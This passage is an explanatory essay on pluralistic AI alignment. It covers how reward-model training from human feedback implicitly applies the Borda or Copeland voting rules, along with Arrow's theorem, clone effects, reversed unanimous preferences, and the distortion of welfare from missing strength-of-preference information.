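# Pluralistic AI alignment and social choice: combining stakeholders' conflicting values, and what happens when the most affected party cannot take part

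## Stakeholders, conflicting values and the basics of social choice

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system answer to people whose values conflict. It is part of value alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Many proposals for pluralistic alignment draw on social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences combine into a collective decision. Economists and political theorists developed the theory for elections and public policy, and some of its best-known results date from eighteenth-century France.

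Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, splits value alignment into a technical part, how to encode values so that a system reliably does what it ought to do, and a normative part, which values to encode. Gabriel doubts that engineers can finish the technical part and leave the normative part for later. Reinforcement learning maximises a numerical reward, so it suits moral theories that also maximise something, such as utilitarianism, better than theories based on rights that may not be overridden for the sake of a greater total good.

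The normative part of alignment is harder because "human values" does not name one thing. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the more people one counts, the less their values have in common, until only words like "justice" and "welfare" remain, which are too coarse to steer a system. A claim that a system is aligned is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom. Developers, users, regulators and the people affected by the system may each judge its alignment differently. LaCroix's example is predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will occur so that police can allocate patrols. The software learns from arrest records, which track where police have already been, and the neighbourhoods it affects most have the least access to ways of correcting it.

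A stakeholder is anyone whose interests an AI system's behaviour affects, and a participant is a stakeholder who gives input. The primary stakeholder in a decision is the party whose interests it affects most (in business theory, the term means a group that a company cannot survive without). The primary stakeholder may be neither a user nor a participant. For example, when a hospital consults an AI system about treatment for an unconscious patient, the hospital pays for the system, the doctors type the questions, and the relatives care a great deal about the answers, but the patient, who has the most at stake, gives no input.

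One option is to build a separate system for each group. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) compares this to diners who split up because they cannot agree on a restaurant. This is sometimes sensible, but a national government may want a single system for all its citizens, and systems with different goals may conflict. Separate systems would not help the hospital either, where everyone has a stake in the same decision about a patient.

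### How training collects preferences

Human judgements reach a language model largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes as the standard approach. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the usual steps in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Developers have a model already trained on a large body of text write several responses to the same prompt. Annotators they recruit then compare two responses at a time and pick the better one.

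Developers then use those picks to train a reward model, a function that gives every response a numerical score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that an annotator prefers one response to another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first response's score minus the second's. Equal scores give each response a 50 per cent chance of being picked, and a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded picks as closely as possible. Finally, developers adjust the language model's policy, its probability distribution over responses to each prompt, to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from its starting point.

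The standard reward model takes no account of who preferred what. If 60 of 100 annotators pick the first of two responses, a score gap of about 0.4 fits that perfectly, whether all 100 found the two nearly equal and wavered, or 60 firmly hold one moral view and 40 firmly hold the opposite. Fitting the model averages out noise in the first case but settles a dispute in the second. Halpern and colleagues write that where annotators inherently disagree, reward modelling "becomes a form of preference aggregation", whether or not its designers intended it.

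Conitzer and colleagues turned this observation into a research programme, which came out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. They want developers to decide openly which people give feedback, in what form, and by what rule it is combined. In one proposal, a jury replaces the single annotator. Every juror ranks the same responses, a stated rule merges the rankings into one, and the reward model trains on the merged ranking. They expect fairer systems, fewer blind spots and more public acceptance, but these are not yet results, since theirs is a position paper. They note in a footnote that some stakeholders, such as small children and non-human animals, might need dedicated representatives.

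### Twenty-three voters and three results

It would matter little which rule the jury used if all sensible rules agreed. Conitzer and colleagues give a small example in which they do not. Twenty-three voters rank three options, which could be three draft answers to a question about assisted dying:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
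| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda rule gives an option one point for every option it beats on a ballot, so here 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and none for a third. C collects 12 points from its six first places and 13 from its thirteen second places, 25 in all. B gets 24 and A gets 20. The collective ranking is C, B, A. (Under idealised conditions, as Halpern and colleagues show, reward-model training ranks responses in this same way.)

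Instant runoff counts only first places and eliminates the option with the fewest in each round. B has 9 first places, A has 8 and C has 6, so C goes out first. Of C's six voters, four prefer A and two prefer B, so A beats B by 12 to 11. The final ranking is A, B, C, which puts the Borda winner, C, last.

The ranked-pairs rule starts by comparing options two at a time. Fifteen voters to 8 prefer C to A, 13 to 10 prefer B to C, and 12 to 11 prefer A to B. Since A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, these majorities form what social choice theorists call a majority cycle. The rule accepts majorities in order of their margins, largest first, and discards any that would complete a cycle. It therefore accepts C over A and B over C, then discards A over B, which has a margin of one vote. The resulting ranking is B, C, A.

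So each option wins under one of the three rules, even though the ballots are the same. Each voter has a consistent ranking from best to worst, but the majority preferences form a cycle. A reward model cannot reproduce this cycle because it gives each response a single number, which puts the responses in a fixed order. Any scores it assigns to A, B and C will fail to match at least one majority preference.

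*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that the probability of a cycle approaches one as the pool of annotators grows. Such a result depends heavily on how the proof models preferences and how many options there are. For instance, if voters rank three options at random, cycles occur less than a tenth of the time, however large the electorate. The proof therefore shows what can happen, but it doesn't measure how often real annotators produce cycles.

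### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule, including these three, can meet all of a short list of conditions that each look modest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions.

- The rule has to work for any rankings the voters might hold. (Three voters ranking three options, with ties allowed, can already produce 2,197 different sets of ballots.)
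- The result has to be a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must put it higher. This is unanimity, also known as Pareto efficiency.
- There must be no dictator, meaning no voter whose every strict preference automatically becomes the group's.
- The group's order of any two options must depend only on how the voters order those two. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.

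With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Deciding each pair by majority vote fails the second, as the cycle above shows. The Borda rule fails the last. If two of the four voters who rank C, A, B in the 23-voter example swap A and B, then B gains two points, overtakes C by 26 to 25, and wins. The collective order of B and C reverses even though no voter changed how they rank B against C.

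Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied the theorem to RLHF, treating annotators as voters and model outputs as options, and concluded that no unique voting rule can align AI systems through a democratic process. Mishra also used a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to argue that RLHF cannot align one system with everybody. Sen's theorem is about personal spheres, matters on which one person's preference should be decisive. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the classic example. A prude would like nobody to read a scandalous book, but would rather read it himself than let a lewd neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. If each man decides about his own reading, "nobody" beats "the prude" and "the neighbour" beats "nobody". But both men prefer "the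 prude" to "the neighbour", so respecting that shared preference as well creates a cycle in which every option loses to another.

Mishra advises developers to publish their voting rule and to build models for particular groups or purposes instead of one model for all. The first recommendation is sound, and the 23 voters are enough to justify it. The theorems do not fully support the wider conclusion. Arrow and Sen each proved that no rule can meet certain conditions for every possible set of preferences. This does not show that a given rule fails on the preferences people actually have, let alone that any system built with RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension", as Mishra writes. Mishra illustrates Sen's theorem with two annotators and three statements about a political party, but the example does not produce the conflict, because the annotators disagree about the one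 pair of statements on which they would have to be unanimous.

A more direct reply is to give up one of Arrow's conditions, and most of the field gives up independence. Conitzer and colleagues draw the general lesson from the literature that a rule based on rankings can avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes only if it lets the order of two options depend partly on the others. The Stanford chapter describes a milder condition that the Borda rule does satisfy. Under it, the winner may not switch from one option to another as long as every voter keeps both the order of the two and the number of options between them. In the swap above, two ballots first had A between C and B and then had C and B side by side, so the milder condition permits the flip. This makes sense because putting A between C and B hints that the voter finds C much better than B. But it is only a hint, and using it means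 that an option nobody wants can affect the result by being on the list.

Another response to the impossibility result is to collect more information on each ballot. If voters grade each option (good, acceptable, poor) and the rule ranks options by their median grade, then with an odd number of voters it meets all five conditions, restated for grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this requires voters to mean roughly the same thing by "acceptable"; if their standards differ widely, a closely related impossibility result applies. Using numbers to record how strongly people prefer each option raises the same problem. Sen showed that these numbers do not help unless they can be compared between people, and Arrow had left out strength of preference because he thought such comparisons made no sense.

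The first condition can also be dropped if preferences have enough structure. Suppose all the options lie along one scale and every voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Majority voting among an odd number of voters then never produces a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite wins. Annotators' preferences might come close to this structure if they disagree only about how cautious a response should be, but are unlikely to if the responses differ in politics, tone and length.

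### Adding up views or agreeing on principles

All these replies assume that we should deal with conflicting values by collecting and combining them. Gabriel distinguishes this from another approach, in which people look for principles they can all accept even though they disagree about nearly everything else. The idea comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about how to live, whatever the evidence and argument, but may still agree on rules for a limited subject, each for their own reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights. One person may support them because life is sacred and another because they reduce suffering, without the two having to settle who is right. Where no such agreement exists yet, Gabriel uses Rawls's veil of ignorance thought experiment and asks what principles people would choose for AI if they did not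 know their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel guesses that they would want safety, probably some human control, and perhaps a guarantee that the worst off benefit.

Gabriel prefers principles partly because of the impossibility theorems and partly because a total of satisfied preferences doesn't show how the satisfaction is distributed. But Gabriel acknowledges that existing agreement on principles is limited. A review of 84 AI ethics documents found that they converged on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy, but differed substantially on what the principles meant and to whom they applied. Companies produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in writing them.

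The two approaches also overlap. Principles do not settle every case. The 23 voters could all accept that a model must not lie and still split exactly as they did over A, B and C, if none of the three is a lie. If people vote on the principles themselves, the paradoxes may return, as Gabriel concedes. Combining people's views still requires moral judgement too. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining views only moves the moral decisions elsewhere, often where they are hard to see.

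According to *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020), any scheme that takes its values from a group has to settle who belongs to the group (standing), how to find out what its members value (measurement), and how to combine their answers into one (aggregation). The designers must make these decisions beforehand, because no vote can start until someone has decided who votes, what kind of ballot to use, and how to count the votes.

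RLHF as developers practise it determines whose values count, how they are measured and how they are combined. The values that count are the annotators'. Mishra noted in 2023 that about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, a mix that probably reflects the price of labour more than any theory of representation. Annotators typically pick between two responses and cannot say how much better one is or why. A formula then combines all the picks by fitting a single score to them. OpenAI's system cards, which describe its models, did not at that time report a voting rule.

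## The voting rule hidden in training from human feedback

Developers who train a model on human feedback use a voting rule even if they don't report one. When people disagree, the loss function, the formula that measures how badly a model fits its data, acts as an implicit aggregation rule (An and Du, 2026, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*). For the standard reward model, that rule is the Borda rule, as a short proof shows.

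### How fitting scores becomes an election

Suppose an annotator picks response y over response z. The Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between their scores, r(y) − r(z), into a probability for this pick, and the loss on the comparison is minus the natural logarithm of that probability:

loss = log(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If y is ahead by 3, the loss is 0.05, and if z is ahead by 3, it is 3.05. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss over all the recorded comparisons.

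If every annotator picks y, widening the gap always lowers the total. If some pick z, widening the gap also raises their part of the total, so the total is smallest where the two effects balance. With only two responses, this happens when the predicted share of picks for y equals the actual share. With three or more responses, the scores usually cannot match the actual share for every pair, so they match an average instead.

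The reason lies in the slope of the loss. If r(y) rises slightly, the loss on comparisons between y and z changes in proportion to the predicted probability that y wins minus the actual one. At the minimum, these differences must cancel across all of y's rivals. Write P(y beats z) for the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and r* for the best-fitting scores. Then for every response y:

average over z of 1/(1 + e^(−(r*(y) − r*(z)))) = average over z of P(y beats z)

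Both averages include y itself as a rival, with a win rate of one half, so that they run over the same list for every response. The right-hand side is y's average win rate against a random rival. This is the Borda score on a different scale, since both count how often y beats its rivals. The left-hand side depends on y only through r*(y) and rises with r*(y). So a response with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward.

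Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) restated the result for RLHF with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects an annotator's judgement but isn't given to the reward model, such as the annotator's own values. The theorem requires that the developer know the true share of annotators on each side of every pair, which would take unlimited data, and that each response have its own score that training can adjust freely. Developers often add a small penalty on large scores, because a response that always wins would otherwise get an infinite one. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that this penalty doesn't change the order of the responses.

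The 23 voters from the previous section gave C 25 Borda points, B 24 and A 20. If a reward model trains on all their pairwise preferences, the scores come out at about 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A, which is the Borda order. The fit to the individual pairs is poor:

| Comparison | Voters who prefer the first option | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | 65% | 57% |
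| C over B | 43% | 51% |
| B over A | 48% | 56% |

Every prediction is off by eight percentage points, but the errors cancel in each option's average. The fitted order contradicts two of the three majorities, while the ranked-pairs order (B, C, A) contradicts only one.

More data would not remove this error. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* splits a reward model's excess loss into a part that comes from failing to tell responses apart and a part that comes from preferences no single score can fit. The error here is entirely of the second kind. Because each response gets one score, the gaps C − A, A − B and B − C must add up to zero. To match the 23 voters exactly, those gaps would have to be 0.63, 0.09 and 0.26, which add up to 0.98.

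### What the Borda rule favours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so a model trained on these preferences will lean towards red, even though three of the five like blue best.

Red wins because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. A response that does fairly well against everything can outscore one that a majority prefers to every alternative. They also report the classic complaint that the rule systematically favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

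Whether this is a fault depends on the question. If a chatbot must give everyone the same answer about a religious dispute, an answer that no group finds intolerable is arguably the right one, and the two people who rank blue last would probably agree. If the question is which of two jokes is funnier, the same rule will tend to pick the one that offends nobody. A developer might well want different rules for these cases, but standard training uses the same rule for both.

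Scores as close as those of B and C might seem too close to matter. They do matter, because the next stage of training can enlarge the difference. In the idealised case, where training finds the exact optimum, the new probability of each response to a prompt is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores and away from the original model. Suppose the original model gives A, B and C each a third of the time. With β = 1, it ends up giving C 37 per cent of the time, B 35 per cent and A 28 per cent. With β = 10, the figures are 62, 35 and 3, and with β = 50 the model gives C 95 per cent of the time and almost never gives A. This near-monopoly rests on a lead of one Borda point out of 69, and 13 of the 23 voters prefer B to C.

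### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Many developers ask several annotators about the same pair and record only the majority's choice before fitting a model. They do this to remove noise, but Halpern and colleagues point out that it also changes the voting rule.

After this step, each win rate is 1 or 0, so a response's average win rate is the proportion of rivals it beats by majority. Ranking options by the number of majority contests they win is Copeland's rule, which Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951. Among the five people choosing a colour, blue beats both red and green by 3 to 2, so blue now comes first. Among the 23 voters, A, B and C each win one contest and lose one, so they tie, and reward-model training would give them equal scores.

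Copeland's rule follows majority preferences more closely than Borda does, but it ignores the size of each majority. A vote of 51 to 49 counts as much as a vote of 100 to none. If 51 per cent of annotators slightly prefer a response that the other 49 per cent consider an insult, the label records a clear win. Taking the majority label also requires several annotators for each pair. With only one, the data keep their original proportions.

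A choice that looks like routine data cleaning can decide which response wins. I expect few of the engineers who make that choice think of it as choosing a voting rule.

### Near-duplicate responses

Conitzer and colleagues describe a group choosing between a Chinese restaurant and an Indian one. The Chinese restaurant leads by 52 per cent to 48. Then somebody insists on listing each of its two floors as a separate option. Nobody cares much about the floor, so the Chinese restaurant's vote splits evenly, with 26 per cent for each floor. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins, the Indian restaurant now wins with 48 per cent.

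The two floors are what voting theory calls clones, options that every voter ranks next to each other. A rule is independent of clones if adding a clone never changes whether an option outside the group of clones wins, or which one does. Plurality fails this test because a duplicate puts its side at a disadvantage. The Borda rule also fails, but there a duplicate can help its side. Red and green in the colour example are clones, since nobody ranks blue between them. Without green, blue beats red by 3 votes to 2. With green on the list, red, the minority's favourite, wins by 7 points to 6, even though all five people prefer red to green.

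Duplicating one option can also make a third option win. Procaccia and colleagues use a population in which a beats b in 64 per cent of comparisons, b beats c in 64 per cent, and c beats a in 55 per cent. The Borda winner is a. Adding an exact copy of c makes b the winner, because b's strong result against c now counts twice. The same can happen under Copeland's rule. If the 23 voters are offered a copy of C and split evenly between it and the original, B wins two contests and every other option wins one, so B wins what was a three-way tie.

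Developers usually get candidate responses by sampling from a language model, and the samples tend to repeat the same few answers in different wordings. The number of paraphrases of each answer in the data depends on the model and on how developers filter its output. Annotators don't control this number, but it affects the scores.

Developers can find exact copies and merge them. Paraphrases are harder, so Procaccia and colleagues define a property that covers them, robustness to approximate clones. Let the distance between two responses be the distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents text. A training method is robust if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a new response within ε of an existing one has two effects at most:

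- the new response and its neighbour get scores within δ of each other, and
- no response that was already there changes its score by more than δ.

The definition assumes that the recorded comparisons match the population's true preferences, since otherwise a duplicate could add useful data. Standard reward-model training doesn't satisfy the definition, as the example with a, b and c shows.

Their repair weights each response by the share of the space of all possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. The loss on each comparison is then multiplied by the weights of both responses, so many paraphrases of one answer together count for little more than a single answer would.

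They illustrate this with a square with sides of length 1. Responses at three of its corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the third response at (0.9, 1) reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, slightly above the original's 0.375, and the other two responses lose only a little. A closer copy would change the weights less. Training with these weights ranks responses by a weighted average win rate, and Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones as long as no annotator's opinion changes too sharply between neighbouring responses.

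Procaccia and colleagues also ran an experiment with the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After standard training on the original data, descriptions that mentioned romance had the highest average reward. After standard training on data with added near-duplicates, descriptions that mentioned art did. The weighted method gave roughly the same rewards on both datasets. The researchers designed the experiment to bring out the problem, so, as they acknowledge, it does not measure how often duplicates distort real training data.

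The repair also depends on a good measure of the distance between responses. "You should tell your parents" and "you should not tell your parents" share nearly all their words, so an embedding may place them close together even though annotators disagree sharply about them. The proof excludes such cases by assumption. In practice, a developer has to decide which responses count as the same answer, and on a contested moral question people may disagree about that too.

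### A unanimous preference reversed

The Borda rule has faults, but it never overturns a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers x to y, then anyone who prefers y to a third response also prefers x to that response. So x gets at least as many votes as y against every other response, and it also beats y head to head, which gives it a higher Borda score.

Real reward models lose this guarantee because they cannot store a separate score for every response. They must score text that no annotator has seen, so they compute every score from a response's features with one formula. In the simplest version, a linear reward, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the response's embedding, and training adjusts only the weights. Changing a weight to correct one comparison changes the scores of other responses too.

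In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that a linear reward learned from human feedback can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. Their theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide family of other convex loss functions. It holds even if the training data include every annotator's complete ranking and a linear reward could reproduce each ranking individually.

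Their example has two camps and six responses: three that lie far apart, and a near-copy of each. The camps disagree about every pair except one, a response c and its copy c′, where both prefer the copy. The best-fitting weights depend almost entirely on the disputes between distant responses. Because c and c′ are so close together, ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the total loss, and the weights that best settle the disputes put c above c′. (The published proof gives a wrong value for one camp's weights, which Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note can be corrected without affecting the result.)

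*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows the same mechanism with a single voter. Suppose responses have two features, which the voter weights at 0.5 and 1. Response a has feature values (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.1, 0.1). The voter therefore values a at 0.5, c at 0.05 and b at 0, and prefers c to b. If training is limited to weights whose squares add up to 1, the loss is smallest with weights of about 0.999 and 0.05, which put c below b. Weights in the voter's own proportions would rank all three correctly, but their total loss is 1.68, compared with 1.34 for the weights that minimize it.

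Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget. Two of the three comparisons involve *a*, which is far from the others along the first feature, so using the budget on that feature lowers the loss most. Almost none of it goes to the small difference between *b* and *c*.

Without a limit on their size, training could scale up the voter's own weights until all three comparisons had almost no loss. Real training often sets no explicit limit, but disagreement among annotators creates one. When some prefer x to y and others prefer y to x, a large gap between the two scores in either direction increases the loss, which keeps the weights small. Disputes therefore use up the limited weight available, and the model can fail to reflect a preference that everyone shares if it concerns a small or unusual difference.

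Hundreds of annotators will almost never be unanimous, but a rule that can override all of them can presumably override 95 per cent of them as well. Unanimity is also much more likely when there are few voters. Hollender and Kraiczy apply the theory to constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which written principles guide the comparisons. If each principle counts as a voter and there are only three (be helpful, be honest, be harmless), many comparisons will be unanimous. If the rule reverses one of these comparisons, a response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than another can still earn a higher reward.

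### Attempts to restore the guarantees

Recording only the majority winner of each comparison does not solve the problem. Ge and colleagues show that it guarantees pairwise majority consistency: if the majority preferences form a ranking without cycles, and a linear reward can produce that ranking, training will find it. But sometimes no linear reward can match every majority, so the learned ranking must contradict at least one. Because the labels do not distinguish a 51 per cent majority from a unanimous one, the ranking may contradict a preference that everyone shares. This applies to every linear rule that uses only the direction of majorities.

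Ge and colleagues therefore designed a rule that treats unanimous preferences as fixed. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the response with the most majority wins among those that a linear reward could put there without breaking any unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both properties, but it assumes that some linear reward can respect all the unanimous preferences together, and it returns nothing if none can.

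Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. They add a small correction to each response's linear score, and compute the smallest total correction needed to match every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as the cycles allow. A new response has no correction, so only the linear part is useful after training. A second version of their method therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong.

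They tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, an experimental AI mediator that drafts statements for groups of people who disagree. In each of 2,710 small elections, five people ranked four statements. The researchers drew 500 elections at a time and compared how often each method's linear reward reversed the voters' preferences:

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Majority preferences reversed |
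|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry training | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest total correction | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Correction plus penalty on errors | 0.44% | 1.72% |

This is useful evidence that the failure occurs outside specially built examples, at least for linear rewards on a fixed embedding. It also suggests that the loss function was the main cause, since other linear rewards on the same embedding satisfied nearly all the preferences. The low error rates are weaker evidence of how the repair would perform in use, because the test counted errors on the same comparisons that the methods had fitted. With 768 adjustable weights for 2,000 statements, a method that optimizes directly for those comparisons should do well on them. A developer needs to know how it ranks statements that were not used in fitting. Some of the majority reversals may not be errors, because the Borda rule itself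 sometimes overrules a majority.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that making the reward model more flexible does not by itself remove the problem. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, there are still three voters and a set of responses for which training reverses a unanimous preference. The same is true of neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable limit on the size of their parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

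These proofs construct a hard case for each size of model, and larger models require cases with more responses. A polynomial reward of degree 2 fails on a case with 8 responses, while the case for degree 10 uses 112. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee that reward models will respect unanimous preferences, but they do not show that large models reverse those preferences often. Many real systems also train the embedding along with the rest of the reward model, which gives the scores more freedom than a fixed embedding does.

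In the paper's positive result, each comparison is an arrow from one response's embedding to the other's. If the arrows point evenly in all directions and have equal length, and at least two voters differ in what they value, then a linear reward trained with the usual kinds of loss respects every unanimous preference, including preferences about pairs that nobody compared. Such data don't overrepresent any kind of difference between responses.

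A developer can easily make the arrows equal in length by rescaling each one before computing the loss. Bradley–Terry training can fail even on evenly spread arrows if their length depends on their direction. Lengths can safely vary within a fixed bound if they vary in the same way in every direction and for every voter. Even coverage is much harder to get, because a developer would have to collect more of the rare kinds of comparison or give them more weight, across an embedding's hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Hollender and Kraiczy have not yet worked out how many comparisons would make the coverage even enough.

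Perfectly even data still do not guarantee pairwise majority consistency, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether developers should want it here. If two camps weigh the features differently, pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to follow the first camp entirely when it has 51 per cent of the votes, and the second entirely when the first camp's share falls to 49. They suggest that a compromise between the two would be better in many applications.

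## What pairwise comparisons leave out: strength of preference

A good compromise between two groups depends partly on how much each has at stake. Pairwise comparisons record which response a person picked, but not how much the choice mattered to them. Economists represent strength of preference with utilities, numbers for how good each option is for each person, and add up everyone's utilities to get an option's total welfare. To find the response with the highest total welfare, a developer needs to know how strongly people prefer one response to another, as well as which one they prefer.

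### Equal win rates, unequal welfare

Suppose 100 people in each of two towns, North and South, compare a blunt and a gentle answer to a question about a serious diagnosis. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that each person chooses one answer over the other, with that person's own utilities in place of the reward model's scores.

| Group | People | Utility gap | Chance of picking blunt | Expected picks of blunt |
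|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, strong view | 20 | 2.20 in favour of blunt | 90% | 18 |
| North, mild view | 80 | 0.41 in favour of gentle | 40% | 32 |
| South, strong view | 20 | 2.20 in favour of gentle | 10% | 2 |
| South, mild view | 80 | 0.41 in favour of blunt | 60% | 48 |

In both towns, the blunt answer wins 50 per cent of the time. In North, the strong preferences for the blunt answer add up to 43.9 and the mild preferences for the gentle answer add up to 32.4, so the blunt answer is better by 11.5. In South, the gentle answer is better by the same amount. A developer who sees only the picks can't tell which town they came from, however many picks they see.

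This happens because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as the utility gap grows. A gap of 2.20 is more than five times as large as a gap of 0.41, but it moves the probability only four times as far from one half. Halpern and colleagues note that the same problem arises with any formula for turning utility gaps into probabilities, unless the formula is linear. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes more generally that nobody can learn a population's average reward from anonymous preferences.

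If a developer could ask one person the same question many times and get independent answers, the share of times they picked each option would reveal the gap. Nine picks in ten means a gap of 2.20. Anonymous, pooled data mix this variation in each person's answers with disagreement between people. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that some apparent disagreement may arise because a forced choice hides answers other than the two on offer.

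### How much welfare a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much welfare can be lost because this information is missing. They measure the loss using distortion, a concept from social choice theory. Distortion is the best average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the welfare they could have had.

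In their model, every utility lies between 0 and 1, and a person picks y over z with probability

1/(1 + e^(−η × (utility of y − utility of z)))

The parameter η (eta) measures how reliably people pick the response they like better. At η = 0 they choose at random. At η = 4.6 they pick the worst possible response over the best possible one 1 per cent of the time, and as η grows their choices become deterministic.

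Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion better than

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η))

which is close to η/2 unless η is small. At η = 4.6 it is 2.34, so even with unlimited annotators no rule can guarantee more than 43 per cent of the best achievable average utility.

The proof uses a population much like the two towns. A minority has utility 1 for a special response, a, and 0 for every other response. The majority has utility 0 for a and a small utility for every other response. If that small utility is 0.1 and η = 4.6, a minority of 18.7 per cent makes every comparison come out at 50:50. The average utility of a is then 0.187, 2.3 times the 0.081 of every other response. But the comparisons don't distinguish a from the other responses, so a rule can choose a only by luck, and when there are many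 responses it will nearly always choose another one.

Standard RLHF does worse than this floor. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, it selects the Borda winner, whose distortion for large η lies between about η and a multiple of η². At η = 4.6, that distortion is proven to be at most 5.5. Maximal lotteries, explained in the next section, reach the floor exactly.

The guarantee gets worse as annotators become more consistent, even though a developer would normally prefer consistent annotators. Someone who always picks their favourite, however slight the advantage, doesn't show how much they care. If people pick the worst response over the best only once in 10,000 comparisons, the floor rises to 4.6. In the older literature on voting, where voters always choose the option they prefer, the Borda rule's distortion is infinite.

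The penalty that keeps a model near its starting point can make RLHF's distortion much worse. Gölz and colleagues describe three responses, a, b and c. Nearly everyone loves c, mildly likes a and gets nothing from b, while a tiny minority likes only b. The original model almost never writes c, and the penalty stops training from changing that, so the trained model favors whichever of a and b has the higher reward. Most of the comparisons involve c, which usually beats both, but the minority's votes give b slightly more wins against c than a gets, so b has the higher reward. The model ends up writing b, although almost everyone prefers a. In cases like this, the distortion grows exponentially with η.

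Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace this exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the original model writes. They show that if the two match, and training caps the rewards, RLHF's distortion is at most a constant times η, and no rule can improve on this by more than that constant factor. Developers are probably close to this case if they collect comparisons of their own model's responses, but may not be if they reuse comparisons of another model's.

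These figures are all worst cases, not estimates of what real systems lose. But they show that collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't remove the loss.

### Total welfare and its distribution

Even a developer who knew every utility would have to decide what to maximize. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response with a utility of 2 for everyone and another with a utility of 3 for half the people and 1 for the other half. The average utility is 2 for both, so a developer maximizing total welfare would consider them equally good.

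Nash welfare multiplies utilities instead of adding them. For two people, the even response scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the uneven one scores 3 × 1 = 3, so the even one wins. The two would tie if the better-off person's utility in the uneven response were 4. An uneven response can therefore still win under Nash welfare, but the better-off person must gain more than under total welfare.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) considers another option, which is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. The even response keeps its score of 2, and the uneven one falls to 2 minus the multiple the developer chose.

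One comparison per person can't support either of these measures, because a population that hardly cares and one split into two bitterly opposed halves both produce win rates of 50 per cent.

### What richer questions recover

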